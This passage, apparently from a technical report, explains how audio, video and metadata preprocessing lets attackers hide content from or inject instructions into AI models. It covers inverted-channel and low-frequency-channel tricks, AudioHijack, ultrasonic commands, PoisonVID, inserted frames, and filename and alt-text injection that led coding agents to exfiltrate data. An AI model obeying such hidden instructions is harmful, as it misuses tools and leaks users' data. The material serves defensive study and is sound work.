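A text filter can search speech only if it is transcribed, just as it can search the words in an image only if OCR extracts them. But a transcript leaves out tone, background noise and usually who is speaking. A model that encodes the sound directly, as a vision model encodes an image, receives all of these, along with any changes to the sound that contain no recognisable words.

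### What averaging does

The simplest downmix averages the audio channels. For stereo,

m = (L + R) / 2

where L and R are the left and right samples at one moment. Suppose three successive samples on the left are 0.4, −0.2 and 0.3, and the right has the exact negatives, −0.4, 0.2 and −0.3. Each average is 0, so the model receives silence. A person wearing headphones hears the voice in both ears, because each ear gets one audio channel and an inverted waveform sounds the same as the original. A wrongly wired cable can cause this by accident.

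The inversion can also affect a single word. If the surveyor says "the roof is not safe" and only "not" is inverted in the right channel, the model receives "the roof is safe" with a short gap, so the model view is no longer complete in Liu and Ming's terms.

Film sound commonly has six audio channels: left, right, centre, two surrounds behind the listener and one for low-frequency effects. Mixing them down to one channel with a plain average gives each a weight of one sixth. ITU's *Multichannel stereophonic sound system with and without accompanying picture* (2022), the international standard BS.775-4, gives different weights for this downmix.

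| Audio channel | Plain average | ITU weights |
|---|---|---|
| Left, right | 0.1667 each | 0.7071 each |
| Centre | 0.1667 | 1.0000 |
| Left surround, right surround | 0.1667 each | 0.5000 each |
| Low-frequency effects | 0.1667 | not included |

Suppose the centre channel carries a voice at a level of 0.3, the low-frequency channel carries a hidden sound at 0.6, and the other channels are silent. A plain average reduces the voice to 0.05 and the hidden sound to 0.10. The ITU weights keep the voice at 0.3 and remove the hidden sound.

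The standard limits the low-frequency audio channel to sounds below 120 Hz, too low for intelligible words, and requires the main channels to contain everything essential. But an uncompressed file can store ordinary speech in the low-frequency channel. A listener whose equipment ignores that channel would not hear the speech, while a model whose input is a plain average of all the channels would receive it.

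As with transparent images, what a person perceives depends on the equipment. *Deploying Enhanced Speech Feature Decreased Audio Complaints at SVT Play VOD Service* (Bidner, Lindberg and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual formula for converting six audio channels to stereo, which omits the low-frequency channel. The media server Jellyfin offers a downmix that also discards it. The default downmix in ClearView Flex, a video-review service from Sohonet, keeps it, and a home cinema with a subwoofer plays it.

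For models that accept two audio channels, vLLM's code keeps the first two channels and drops the rest. The first two are usually left and right, and the third is usually the centre, which the Swedish broadcaster SVT has reserved for speech in new programmes since 2020. A model could therefore receive a programme's music without its dialogue.

### CVE-2026-34760

On 30 March 2026, vLLM's developers published an advisory, *Downmix Implementation Differences as Attack Vectors Against Audio AI Models* (2026), about combining audio channels by plain average. vLLM did this because librosa, a Python library for processing sound, averages all channels by default. GitLab's *CVE-2026-34760* (2026) lists vLLM versions from 0.5.5 up to, but not including, 0.18.0 as affected.

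GitLab describes an attacker who puts normal speech in the front audio channels and interference in the low-frequency channel. Listeners would hear the speech, but the interference could make a moderation system miss banned words or a voice login accept the wrong recording. These are scenarios without measured success rates.

Version 0.18.0 contains the fix, which removed librosa from vLLM's audio software. On 22 March, a contributor, zhewenl (2026), drafted a reversal of that change because an automated test of sound inside video had begun to fail. The code documented for a later version still averages audio channels by default, as vLLM did before, so the fix did not add the ITU weights to that function. A six-channel file might still be averaged this way if the decoder has not already downmixed it. An operator can check by sending a file with a harmless word in only the low-frequency channel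 and asking for a transcript.

GitLab gives the flaw a severity of 5.9 out of 10, while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2299* (2026) gives it 7.1. The scores differ only because GitLab rates the attack's complexity as high and OSV rates it as low. Anyone with an audio editor can make the file, which supports OSV's rating. GitLab's is also defensible, because the attack depends on the server accepting six-channel files and on listeners having equipment that ignores one of the channels. Both GitLab and OSV assume that the attacker needs an account, but a default vLLM installation doesn't require one. NVD published *CVE-2026-34760* (2026) on 2 April without its own score.

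### What a model can't tell from one audio channel

You et al. tested how much a downmix reduces a capable model's performance. They asked 416 questions about where the sounds in stereo recordings came from and whether they moved. Their own model, SpheraAudio, received both channels, while Gemini 3.1 Pro received only their average, (L + R)/2.

| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro, average only | SpheraAudio, full stereo |
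|---|---|---|
| Left or right (71 questions) | 46.5% | 95.8% |
| Position from side to side (73) | 19.2% | 93.2% |
| Movement (272) | 50.4% | 85.3% |

Gemini does about as well as guessing at telling left from right, as expected, because averaging the two channels removes any difference between them. The researchers averaged the channels themselves before sending the sound, so the result doesn't show how Google's own software handles a stereo upload. SpheraAudio had extra training on stereo recordings, which accounts for part of its lead.

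SpheraAudio avoids the loss by converting stereo into a sum and a difference:

W = (L + R) / 2 and Y = (L − R) / 2

The original audio channels are then L = W + Y and R = W − Y, so no information is lost. For an inverted pair, W is silent and Y contains the whole voice. But SpheraAudio's encoder for words and other content receives only W, while a separate encoder for direction receives both. The model might therefore locate an inverted voice without recognising the words. You et al. did not test this case.

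### Resampling

Sound sampled at 16,000 samples a second can represent frequencies only up to 8,000 Hz. If software reduces a recording to this rate without first filtering out higher frequencies, they reappear as lower ones, the same aliasing that turns fine detail in a photograph into a coarse pattern. A tone at a frequency f between 8,000 and 16,000 Hz comes out at 16,000 − f Hz. A faint tone at 15,000 Hz, which many adults can't hear, would become clearly audible at 1,000 Hz.

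Proper resamplers filter the sound first, which prevents this. The filter also removes real sounds, so a model can't answer a question about a 10,000 Hz whistle that the clerk hears in the recording. The result can also change with a software update. An earlier version of vLLM resampled with librosa or the scientific library SciPy, while the later code uses FFmpeg's resampler by default.

The abstract of the Black Hat Europe talk on image scaling lists audio transformations among the other preprocessing steps that can allow prompt injections. It does not identify any audio product that the presenters attacked or give a success rate for audio attacks. Aliasing in a model's audio resampler is therefore a plausible attack with no published measurements.

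### Instructions hidden in a recording

An attacker can speak an instruction in a recording, but the user may hear it. Chen and colleagues developed a less obvious method, AudioHijack, which makes small changes to an ordinary recording. These changes steer the model towards starting its reply with text the attacker chose, and the model then acts on that text as if the user had asked for it. The method makes the changes resemble room echo, because added noise would be easier to notice.

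The attacker needs a copy of the model, including its weights, to calculate the changes, but doesn't need to know what the user will ask. For each target reply, the researchers prepared a 15-second recording using 100 user instructions and tested it with 100 others. They attacked 13 downloadable models from companies and universities, including Qwen2-Audio, Kimi-Audio and Voxtral-Mini.

The average attack success rate was between 79% and 96%, depending on the attacker's goal, such as making the model claim that a recording was empty, give out a malicious link or misuse a tool. SpeechGPT was much harder to control, with success rates of 15% to 42%. It represents sound with only 1,000 tokens, which probably leaves an attacker less room for fine adjustments. Voxtral-Mini was also somewhat harder to misuse when the attack required two tools in a row, reading the user's calendar and then emailing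 it to the attacker. This attack succeeded only 59% of the time because the model often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

Chen and colleagues then sent the recordings to commercial services from Microsoft and Mistral. The recordings caused tool misuse 58% of the time on Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal, 65% on Mistral's smaller Voxtral model and 41% on its larger one. The researchers used only recordings that had already worked on their own copies, so a new recording would succeed less often. The services also ran models closely related to the downloadable ones, so the results are weak evidence about models whose makers have released nothing similar.

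The altered section can be a small part of a longer recording. Against Gemma-3n, a small Google model, attacks that altered 15 seconds of a one-minute recording succeeded 97% of the time, but the success rate fell to 58% in a ten-minute recording. Doubling the altered section to 30 seconds raised the ten-minute rate to 89%.

The paper calls the changes imperceptible based on computed measures of sound quality, but no listeners took part. By one measure, the difference between the altered recording and its reference was less than about a seven-hundredth of the recording's power. That reference was the original with echo already added, so the figure doesn't count the echo. Someone who knows the original recording might well notice the echo, but a first-time listener would have nothing to compare it with.

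### Instructions played while the user speaks

An attacker in the same room can also play sound while a person talks to a voice assistant. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten kinds of these sounds, including commands in a foreign language, speech disguised as noise, and speech carried on ultrasound. The attacker has no access to the model and can't control what the user says.

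The researchers mixed the sounds with user requests and gave the mixtures to 11 models that had simulated tools. The average attack success rate was 49.4%. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate, 69.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the lowest, 27.0%. Flash-Lite carried out only 42% of ordinary requests even without an attack, so its low rate doesn't mean that it was better protected. Gemini 3 Pro carried out 93% of ordinary requests without an attack, but only 41% when someone else's command was playing.

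Attack success depended more on the type of sound than on the model. Speech carried on ultrasound succeeded 81.6% of the time, while whispered speech succeeded 5.8% of the time. Ultrasonic attacks need a physical microphone, because its slightly nonlinear response to strong ultrasound recreates the speech at ordinary frequencies. Tests that play the sound over the air are therefore better evidence about these attacks than tests that mix it into a file. The attacks threaten live assistants rather than the clerk's uploaded recordings.

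In those tests, with the loudspeaker half a metre away, the average rate across attacks was 69% when the loudspeaker faced the device and 28% when it was to the side. Foreign-language commands worked in 10 of 12 combinations of three models and four distances, from 2 to 5 metres. The researchers report one outcome for each combination, so these results show only that the attack can work at those distances.

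Twenty volunteers from the researchers' laboratory, aged 20 to 40, used a commercial phone, the Doubao AI Smartphone, while audio attacks played. They rarely noticed the ultrasonic commands, and the phone carried out about 60% of them. They often noticed attacks disguised as noise. When the attacks used a foreign language or a dialect, the volunteers tended to hear a voice without understanding it. In one demonstration, the phone sent its live location to the attacker by text message.

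Neither study reports whether the attacks survive lossy compression, such as MP3 conversion or a phone call. Liu and colleagues use "dynamic compression" in a different sense, to mean fitting the command into the time while the user is speaking and evening out its loudness. AudioHijack also has no published over-the-air tests, so its success rates apply to files that arrive unchanged.

### When a transcript becomes the input

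A machine-made transcript can mislead a later model without any attack. Unlike a subtitle file, which the sender supplies, it comes from the pipeline itself, so people and programs have more reason to trust it. The usual measure of its quality is the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of added words, and N the number of words actually spoken. For Chinese, researchers usually count characters instead.

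You et al. recently reported that a 4-billion-parameter model trained on both ordinary and spatial recordings had a word error rate of 4.4% on FLEURS, a collection of sentences read aloud, and a character error rate of 8.1% on Mandarin meetings. At 4.4%, the transcript of a ten-minute, 1,500-word commentary would have about 66 errors. Larger commercial models may do better, but recordings made on a windy roof are harder to transcribe than sentences read aloud.

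An update that improves transcription of one kind of speech can worsen it for another. The same training reduced the error rate on Mandarin meetings from 15.4% to 8.1%, but raised it from 7.7% to 12.7% on the Chinese part of Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings. A company that changes its transcriber needs to test the new one on recordings like the company's own.

The rate also gives every word equal weight. If the surveyor says the repair will cost fifteen thousand and the 1,500-word transcript has fifty thousand, the mistake adds less than 0.1% to the rate. The assistant may then recommend a payment that is 35,000 too high.

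Some speech recognisers produce text for stretches of audio in which nobody speaks. They generate a transcript by choosing likely next words, much as a language model does, and can keep doing so when there is no speech to transcribe. The output may be a fluent sentence that gives a later model no sign of the error.

Word error rate can't measure invented words on a silent recording, because the formula divides by the number of words in the reference transcript, which is zero. The benchmarks that You and colleagues used contain speech, so their figures don't measure how often a model invents words during silence. A useful test would count the words a model invents in an hour of silence and in an hour of wind or machinery noise.

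Downmixing can create this silence. If one channel of the surveyor's stereo file is inverted, the two channels cancel out the voice when they are combined, and the recogniser may write something the surveyor never said. The clerk, who hears a normal commentary through headphones, would have no reason to suspect the file.

### Defences

The ITU weights remove words hidden in the low-frequency audio channel. They don't help with an inverted pair, because left and right have equal weights and still cancel (0.7071 × 0.4 − 0.7071 × 0.4 = 0). They also create a new mismatch for people whose equipment plays the low-frequency audio channel. GitLab warns that a model can lose accuracy if its training recordings went through a different downmix, so an operator should repeat the accuracy tests after changing the weights.

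Checking each audio channel before the downmix can reveal cancellation. If left and right both have power P, the average has power

P(1 + ρ) / 2

where ρ is their correlation. Identical audio channels have a ρ of 1 and keep all their power. Unrelated ones have a ρ of 0 and lose half, and an exact inversion has a ρ of −1 and loses everything. The pipeline has to make this comparison over short stretches of time. An inverted word that lasts half a second takes up less than 0.1% of a ten-minute recording, so the total would hardly change. Some music has deliberately inverted effects, so a large loss of power is a reason for a closer check, not for rejecting the file.

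For that closer check, the pipeline can transcribe each audio channel separately and compare the results with the downmix transcript. A word that appears on the left and right but not in the downmix has been cancelled, and a word that appears only in the low-frequency channel is suspicious. This takes much more computation, since a six-channel file needs seven transcripts instead of one. If the separate transcripts agree and only the downmix is wrong, the software can use one of the channels instead.

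Band limits help in a few cases. Filtering the low-frequency audio channel at 120 Hz, as the standard requires, removes intelligible words and leaves the rumble. Filtering before resampling prevents aliasing. Neither filter stops spoken commands carried on ultrasound, because the microphone converts them to audible frequencies before the software receives the samples. The filters don't remove AudioHijack's changes either, because those share the frequencies of the recording.

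Comparing the output of two recognisers should catch many invented sentences, since two programs are unlikely to produce the same one unless they were trained on similar data. The comparison would also catch wrong prices, as with two OCR programs, unless both made the same mistake. It probably wouldn't detect AudioHijack, which leaves the original speech in place. Giving an agent only the transcript could block that attack, because it targets a model that processes the sound directly. None of the studies tested this, and an attacker could target the recogniser instead.

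Chen and colleagues tested several other defences against AudioHijack. A warning in the prompt reduced the attack success rate by less than seven percentage points for most goals. Asking the model to check its own answer caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless answers. A detector that compared the model's output before and after resampling, filtering or similar changes to the audio did little better than guessing.

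The best detector compared the model's attention to the recording with its attention to the user's request. It found 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. When the attacker adapted, those figures fell to 69% and 90%, while the attack's success rate fell by at most ten percentage points. The detector needs access to the model's internal calculations, so a company that uses a model through an API normally can't run it.

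Liu and colleagues built a defence against sounds played over a user's voice. It separates the mixed audio into two voices, checks whether they belong to the same speaker and transcribes the second. If the second voice belongs to someone else and contains meaningful words, the software blocks the request. The table shows average attack success rates for some of the sounds they tested.

| Sound | No defence | With voice separation |
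|---|---|---|
| Speech carried on ultrasound | 81.6% | 34.0% |
| Foreign language | 72.4% | 29.0% |
| High-frequency speech | 70.6% | 2.3% |
| Dialect | 56.2% | 18.8% |

The defence wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of harmless requests in a station, a street, a bus and a park, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in an office meeting. Other people's conversation is hard to distinguish from an attack without a sample of the user's voice. Registering that voice could help, but an attacker might replay or imitate it.

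The pipeline can also save the downmixed, resampled recording and use it as the canonical copy. If the clerk plays that copy, an inverted commentary is silent and a voice from the low-frequency audio channel is audible. The copy has only one audio channel, so every player uses the same mix. This does not protect against AudioHijack, since the clerk would hear an ordinary commentary with a slight echo.

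## Video and sparse frames

Most models receive a video as a limited number of still frames, sometimes with its soundtrack or a transcript. The pipeline chooses the frames and then compresses them. The model can therefore miss an event that a viewer sees, and its few frames can include one that the viewer barely notices.

### From a video to tokens

Suppose the surveyor's ten-minute inspection video runs at 30 frames a second, for a total of 18,000 frames. Some software uses uniform sampling, which takes a fixed number of frames at equal intervals, however long the video is. vLLM's default limit, for example, is 32 frames. Other software samples at a fixed rate. Google says Gemini takes one frame a second by default, so it would receive 600 frames.

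Keyframe selection starts with a larger pool of frames and keeps the most useful ones. Some selectors only discard near-duplicates. Prompt-guided selectors score each frame by how well it matches the user's question. In the experiments in *ProbFaS* (2026), prompt-guided selectors score one frame per second and keep 32. For the surveyor's video, they would keep 32 of 600 scored frames.

The number of frames depends on how many tokens the model accepts:

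N × P + L ≤ B

Here N is the number of frames, P the tokens per frame, L the tokens in the question and B the model's token limit. At Gemini's higher resolution, a frame takes 258 tokens, so all 18,000 frames of a ten-minute video would take 4.6 million, while the models accept about one million. Sampling one frame a second, and including the sound at 32 tokens a second, takes 174,000.

Many models also merge tokens within a frame. Averaging each two-by-two block reduces a 14 × 14 grid of 196 tokens to a 7 × 7 grid of 49, so four times as many frames fit in the same number of tokens. But a small object then shares a token with its surroundings. Some models also merge tokens between frames. If a model averages four successive frames and a warning sign appears in only one, the frame with the sign contributes a quarter of the result.

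### How much the samples cover

N evenly spaced frames in a video of T seconds are T/N seconds apart. For a passage of d seconds at a random position, the chance that at least one frame falls inside it is

P = d × N / T, up to a maximum of 1

With 32 frames in ten minutes, the gap is 18.75 seconds. The software catches a three-second passage 16% of the time and misses it 84% of the time. If it instead picks each frame independently at random, the chance is

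P = 1 − (1 − d/T)^N

which gives 1 − 0.995³², or about 15%. The table shows both methods for the same passage, with the token cost at 258 tokens per frame.

| Frames | Average gap | Caught, even spacing | Caught, random choice | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 75 s | 4% | 4% | 2,064 |
| 32 | 18.75 s | 16% | 15% | 8,256 |
| 128 | 4.7 s | 64% | 47% | 33,024 |
| 200 | 3 s | 100% | 63% | 51,600 |
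| 600 | 1 s | 100% | 95% | 154,800 |

Choosing frames at random helps mainly against an attacker who knows the sampling times and can fit an 18-second passage between two of 32 fixed frames, so that the model receives none of it. Thirty-two random frames would catch that passage 62% of the time. Keeping the frames equally spaced but picking a random starting point for each video works better. It would catch the 18-second passage 96% of the time, but a three-second passage only 16% of the time.

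Sparse sampling can also miss content in short videos. In one test condition, *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) gave four models the caption, a transcript and eight evenly spaced frames from each video. In a one-minute video, eight frames would miss a three-second passage 60% of the time.

### The omission study

*Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests how often models fail to report harmful footage that viewers can plainly see. It attributes these failures to sparse frame sampling, token merging, and the language model's tendency to neglect visual information when it writes the answer.

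The researchers added violent, criminal or pornographic footage to 200 ordinary videos. One version replaced four seconds at a random position with a harmful clip. Another played the clip throughout the video in the bottom-right corner, at a fifth of the frame's width and height. A third blended the clip into every frame at 50% opacity. Unlike α-Cloak, this changes the visible pixels and doesn't use an alpha channel. The researchers asked five open models directly whether the video contained that kind of harm and counted a "no" as an omission. The table gives the average omission rate (%) across the three kinds of footage.

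| Model | Four-second clip | Corner picture | Blended overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 95 | 90 | 82 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 100 | 71 | 100 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-32B | 93 | 79 | 76 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 97 | 99 | 93 |
| ShareGPT4Video | 98 | 98 | 95 |

Missed frames can't explain all of the first column, because even with only 16 frames from a two-minute video, at least one would fall inside a four-second clip about half the time. A single harmful frame among 16 apparently had little effect on the answer. VideoLLaMA2 and ShareGPT4Video had high omission rates in every condition, so they may be poor at recognising such footage.

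Omissions become more likely in longer videos. With 16 frames, the chance of sampling a four-second clip halves each time the video's length doubles, falling from 53% at two minutes to 11% at ten. The risk of omission therefore grows more slowly than the exponential rate Cao and colleagues describe.

The corner picture covers 4% of the frame, or about two of 49 tokens after merging. LLaVA-Video-7B's omission rate for all three kinds of footage fell below 20% only when the picture was half as wide and half as high as the frame. Raising the overlay's opacity from 30% to 70% made little difference to three of the five models.

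To test the third cause, the researchers compared LLaVA-Video-7B with its image encoder on 100 harmless videos and 100 harmful ones of each kind. Both did well on the harmless videos, but the full model recognised far fewer of the harmful ones than the encoder did. The encoder's output evidently contained information that was missing from the full model's answers. This comparison covered one model, and all five models in the study date from 2024.

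### When the right frame is sampled

In *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?* (September 2026), Zhu, Song and colleagues tried to recover missed footage by cleaning the sampled frames. They tried 11 methods designed to remove adversarial noise, such as compressing or rebuilding the picture, with five open models. They tested each model only on videos it had already missed.

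The cleaning methods recovered 4.9% of videos in which the attacker had tried to keep harmful frames out of the sample, and 3.0% of those with harmful footage in every frame. The footage was part of the picture rather than noise, so the methods had nothing to remove. The choice of model explained about eight times as much of the variation in results as the choice of cleaning method.

Switching off token compression helped more. It raised the recovery rate from 4.8% to 11.0% across two cleaning methods, tested on corner pictures and blended overlays. VideoLLaMA3's rate rose by 28 percentage points on pornography but fell by four on violence. Undoing a two-by-two merge quadruples the tokens per frame, and the models still missed 89% of the videos. The practical benefit may be smaller still, because Zhu and colleagues counted refusals as detections and their measure excludes false alarms on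 harmless videos.

Some events are visible only in the order of the frames. If a roof tile slips when a surveyor presses it, each frame may show an ordinary tile. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (2026) found this problem in AI-generated videos of harmful actions. In three examples, a detector that examined eight frames one at a time gave no frame a score above 0.28, below its alarm threshold of 0.45. A second model classified the same frames as unsafe in the right order but safe when shuffled. With four other video generators, between 29% and 46% of the requests for a harmful sequence of actions produced a video that passed the frame-by-frame check.

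### Attacks on keyframe selection

A prompt-guided selector should help a moderator, because a question about violence gives violent frames high scores. Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* that models using a selector called FRAG overlooked a four-second harmful clip 16.7% of the time, compared with roughly 90% under uniform sampling.

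The PoisonVID attack slightly alters a clip's pixels so that the frame selector gives its frames low scores. People can still plainly see what happens in the clip. The attacker prepares the change on publicly available models and doesn't need access to the target. Across three selectors and six open models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Molmo2-8B, the average attack success rate was between 84% and 97%.

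The attack keeps harmful frames out of the sample. In a paired test, the selector AKS kept an average of 1.69 harmful frames before the alteration and 0.71 after it, while uniform sampling kept 0.92 both times. Selectors that rely less on the scoring model's scores lose fewer harmful frames. An alteration matched to the scoring model kept out of the sample 64% of the harmful frames that AKS would have selected, but only 13% of those that DKS would have selected, because DKS spreads many of its choices over the whole video.

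Platforms usually re-encode uploads, which weakens the attack. Shrinking the video to 360 lines lowered the success rate against AKS from 94% to 46%. Unaltered clips succeeded against AKS 21% to 39% of the time, depending on the model, so shrinking removed most of the attacker's gain. An attacker who expects the conversion could prepare for it. The best of seven other defences, which combined scores from several models, cut the average success rate from 93.2% to 77.5%.

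The researchers replaced each model's own sampling method with a selector, so these results apply to pipelines with an added selector. Qwen3-VL normally takes up to 2,048 evenly spaced frames, so a selector would have nothing to discard from a short video. The researchers left out closed models, whose published descriptions still indicate uniform sampling.

### Frames that viewers barely notice

At 25 frames a second, each frame is on screen for 40 milliseconds. In *Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) showed that frames this brief can determine how software labels a video. In April 2017, they found that Google's Cloud Video Intelligence service based its labels only on the first frame of every second. When they replaced those frames in an animal video with a picture of a car, the top label was "Audi", with 98% confidence. Replacing the second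 frame of each second in a test video had no effect.

Inserting one picture every two seconds was still enough, as was inserting a blend of 25% car image and 75% original frame once a second.

Hosseini and colleagues relied on earlier findings that people need about 50 milliseconds to take in a picture. Viewers might still notice a flash without being able to tell what it showed. *Just One Moment* (2020) asked viewers about a subtler attack that altered one frame to fool action-recognition software. The change was hard to notice in the moving video but fairly easy to detect in a still picture.

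Gemini also samples one frame a second by default, but there seem to be no published tests of inserted frames on its current versions. The attack depends on predictable sampling times, so random sampling works well against false labels. If the attacker replaces one frame in 25, only about 4% of randomly sampled frames will show the inserted picture. Hosseini and colleagues simulated random sampling by replacing two randomly chosen frames per second, and none of the resulting labels described the inserted picture.

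Random sampling gives less protection against prompt injection, because one frame can contain a complete instruction. If one in every 25 frames is inserted, a random sample of 32 frames has a 73% chance of including at least one inserted frame.

In *MMA-SafetyBench*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) put a forged system alert in the last frame that the model received from each of 191 videos. The attack succeeded 70.2% of the time against GPT-5, 55.0% against Gemini 3 Pro and 47.1% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. A prompt that told the models to treat what they saw as evidence, not as instructions, lowered these rates to 61.8%, 50.3% and 39.8%. The researchers chose a frame they knew the model would receive, so the rates don't account for the chance that a sampler would skip it. All three models now have successors.

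### Picture, soundtrack and time stamps

The pipeline keeps the soundtrack continuous but samples only some of the frames. With 32 frames from a ten-minute video, a spoken remark can be more than nine seconds from the nearest frame. If a surveyor says "this one is cracked" while the camera moves along a roof, the model may connect the remark with an undamaged tile. This can happen even when the words and pictures are both accurate, because the pipeline has not preserved which words go with which picture.

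An attacker can also make a video's audio contradict its pictures. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) did this by adding speech that stated a wrong answer and leaving the pictures unchanged.

Time stamps can be wrong too. Phones often record at a variable frame rate, and some software calculates a frame's time by dividing the frame number by the nominal rate. If a phone averaged 24 frames a second and the software assumes 30, frame 7,200 gets a time of 4:00 instead of 5:00. Software can avoid this error by reading the time stored with each frame, although a sender can edit the stored times.

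A timestamp in a model's answer is weak evidence that the model received a frame from that moment. The omission study lists nine cases in which a model correctly reported harm and then had to say when it occurred, and all nine answers were wrong. In one case, the model placed the harm 59 minutes into a video that lasted 1 minute 52 seconds.

### Defences

Denser sampling is the only one of these defences that can guarantee that a short passage is sampled. Guaranteeing this for a three-second passage in a ten-minute video takes 200 evenly spaced frames, which use 6.25 times as many tokens as 32 frames. Gemini's low-resolution setting uses 66 tokens per frame, which reduces the total for 200 frames from 51,600 tokens to 13,200, but the model may then miss small details. Developers can also set a higher frame rate than the default. The software has to examine every frame to be sure of catching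 a picture that lasts only one.

Scene-change detection compares successive frames, for example by their brightness histograms, and treats a large difference as a cut. Taking a frame from every scene would catch an inserted clip of any length if the software detected the cuts at its start and end. This method also detects brief insertions easily. When Hosseini and colleagues replaced one frame per second of a one-minute video, Google's service reported 60 scenes.

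However, they also hid every real cut in three videos by blending the frames around it, and created a false cut by making one frame slightly brighter. An attacker could therefore fade a harmful clip in gradually, or add so many false cuts that the pipeline runs out of frames. Sampling frames at even intervals and adding more at scene changes is safer than relying on scene changes alone. Detecting scene changes requires decoding the whole video, but comparing the frames uses no model tokens.

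A small detector that takes five milliseconds per frame could check all 18,000 frames of the surveyor's video in 90 seconds of computing. If it wrongly flagged one frame in 1,000, it would raise about 18 false alarms per video. Requiring several flagged frames in a row would reduce the false alarms but miss a one-frame insertion. A detector that examines frames separately would also miss harm that depends on motion. None of these studies tested a detector on every frame. In the PoisonVID tests, a harm detector that checked only the sampled frames reduced the average attack success rate by eight percentage points.

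Asking the model to look again doesn't help if it receives the same frames. PoisonVID tested models over several turns, asking them to detect, describe and recheck the harmful event, and the attack succeeded at least as often as with a single question.

Newer systems can fetch additional frames. In *DynFrame* (2026), the model writes a start time t_s, an end time t_e and a frame rate f, and the software extracts

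N = ⌊(t_e − t_s) × f⌋

frames, up to a limit. Ten seconds at four frames a second would add 40. In September 2026, Google introduced a similar option for Gemini, in which the model chooses which frames, sound or parts of the transcript to load. Doshi and Lučić (2026), in *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini*, report up to 88% fewer tokens, up to 66% lower costs and up to 7% better accuracy than with fixed sampling. The savings are largest for long videos. As PPC Land, a marketing news site, points out, fixed sampling loads every selected frame whether or not it is relevant.

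Those figures come from ordinary benchmarks, not attacks. The method suits a clerk who asks about the chimney, because the model can search for it. But a moderator who asks whether a video contains anything harmful doesn't tell the model where to look, and a misleading soundtrack could lead it to search the wrong part. Google recommends fixed sampling when a task needs precision across the whole clip.

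The pipeline can also save the selected frames with their timestamps as the canonical copy and show them to the clerk. If the assistant reports no visible damage, the clerk can see that the answer is based on 32 frames and ask for more frames of the relevant part of the roof.

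## Metadata, captions, supplied transcripts and attachments

A file often arrives with text that describes it, and sometimes with other files inside it. People seldom open this material, but software often reads it because a caption takes less computation to process than a picture. The program that assembles a model's input determines whether the material reaches the model.

Many vision models receive only pixels. An instruction written into a photograph's metadata doesn't reach such a model, because the decoder passes on only the pixels, unless other software reads the metadata and adds its text to the prompt.

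Photographs have many metadata fields. *Self-Supervised AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) lists those in EXIF, the standard format for camera data. They include the camera's make and model, the editing software, the time, the location and whether the flash fired. Several fields contain free text that anyone can edit.

Pipelines differ in how they handle metadata. The personal assistant in *Jarvis* (2025) saves every photograph as a new JPEG before sending it to a model, which normally removes the camera fields. However, it also uses the name of the photograph's folder to fill gaps in its text record, so a misleading folder name can still enter that record. *CollEX* (2025), a search assistant for scientific collections, deliberately gives its captioning model each image's metadata along with the image, with an instruction that it may use both. A wrong catalogue entry can therefore become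 part of a fluent new caption that doesn't show where the error came from.

*An Edge-First Multimodal Asset Management Studio and Retrieval Engine* (2026) describes software that organises AI-generated pictures. It extracts the prompts and settings that image generators store in hidden fields of the picture files and copies them into common fields. Text planted in the hidden fields could reach any assistant that reads the common ones.

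| Material | Where a person might find it | Step that can put it before a model |
|---|---|---|
| File name | Folder window | An application lists the files in the prompt |
| Camera fields, document properties | "Properties" window | A loader adds the title, author or description to the text |
| Alt text, accessibility labels | Screen reader | A browser agent converts the page's structure into text |
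| Caption | Beside the picture | A search tool returns it with the picture |
| Subtitles | On screen, if switched on | Software uses them instead of transcribing the sound |
| Video description | Below the player, often collapsed | A tool returns it with the video |
| Attached file | Attachment list or side panel | An extractor opens it and adds its text |

### File names

GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, put a list of the files in the open folder into its prompt. *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, by the security company Tenable, describes how a file name could act as an instruction in version 0.28.0. The name was written as an instruction to open the file and follow the directions inside. Claude Sonnet 4, the model behind the assistant, then ran a script that sent data to an outside server. The user only had to open the folder and type something, even a greeting.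 Escaping the name, which stops ordinary software from treating it as code, didn't help because the model could still read the words.

The attack didn't work every time, and some steps needed the user's approval. In October 2025, Microsoft declined to treat it as a vulnerability because the editor already asks users whether they trust a folder. That question does little to protect someone who trusts a project's code without knowing that an AI model can treat file names as instructions. Tenable's *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename* (2025) reports the same flaw in another coding tool, whose maker also cited the trust setting.

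Names in other objects can also carry instructions. Security Boulevard's *compromise openclaw with prompt injections in message objects* (2026) describes a shared contact card with an instruction after the person's name. The screen shows only the first few characters, so the user sees a normal contact and may ask the OpenClaw agent to look it up. The article reports successful attacks but no success rate.

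### Alt text and browser agents

Alt text is a description that a web page's author attaches to an image, mainly for people who can't see it. The browser combines it with headings, button labels and other information into an accessibility tree, which screen readers use to read the page aloud.

Browser agents use the same tree because it is much shorter than the page's HTML. In an example from *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a form field for a weight takes more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines in the tree. The agent receives each element's role, label and description, and whether it is selected. Large trees can still exceed a model's limit. *MCP-Driven Accessibility Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents* (2026) describes an agent that cuts the tree to a fixed number of tokens, so long labels near the top of a page could push later content out.

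Suppose the surveyor's web page has a photograph of a roof with a large hole, but its alt text says "Roof in good condition". The clerk asks an agent whether the roof is damaged. An agent that uses only the tree receives a line such as

image 'Roof in good condition'

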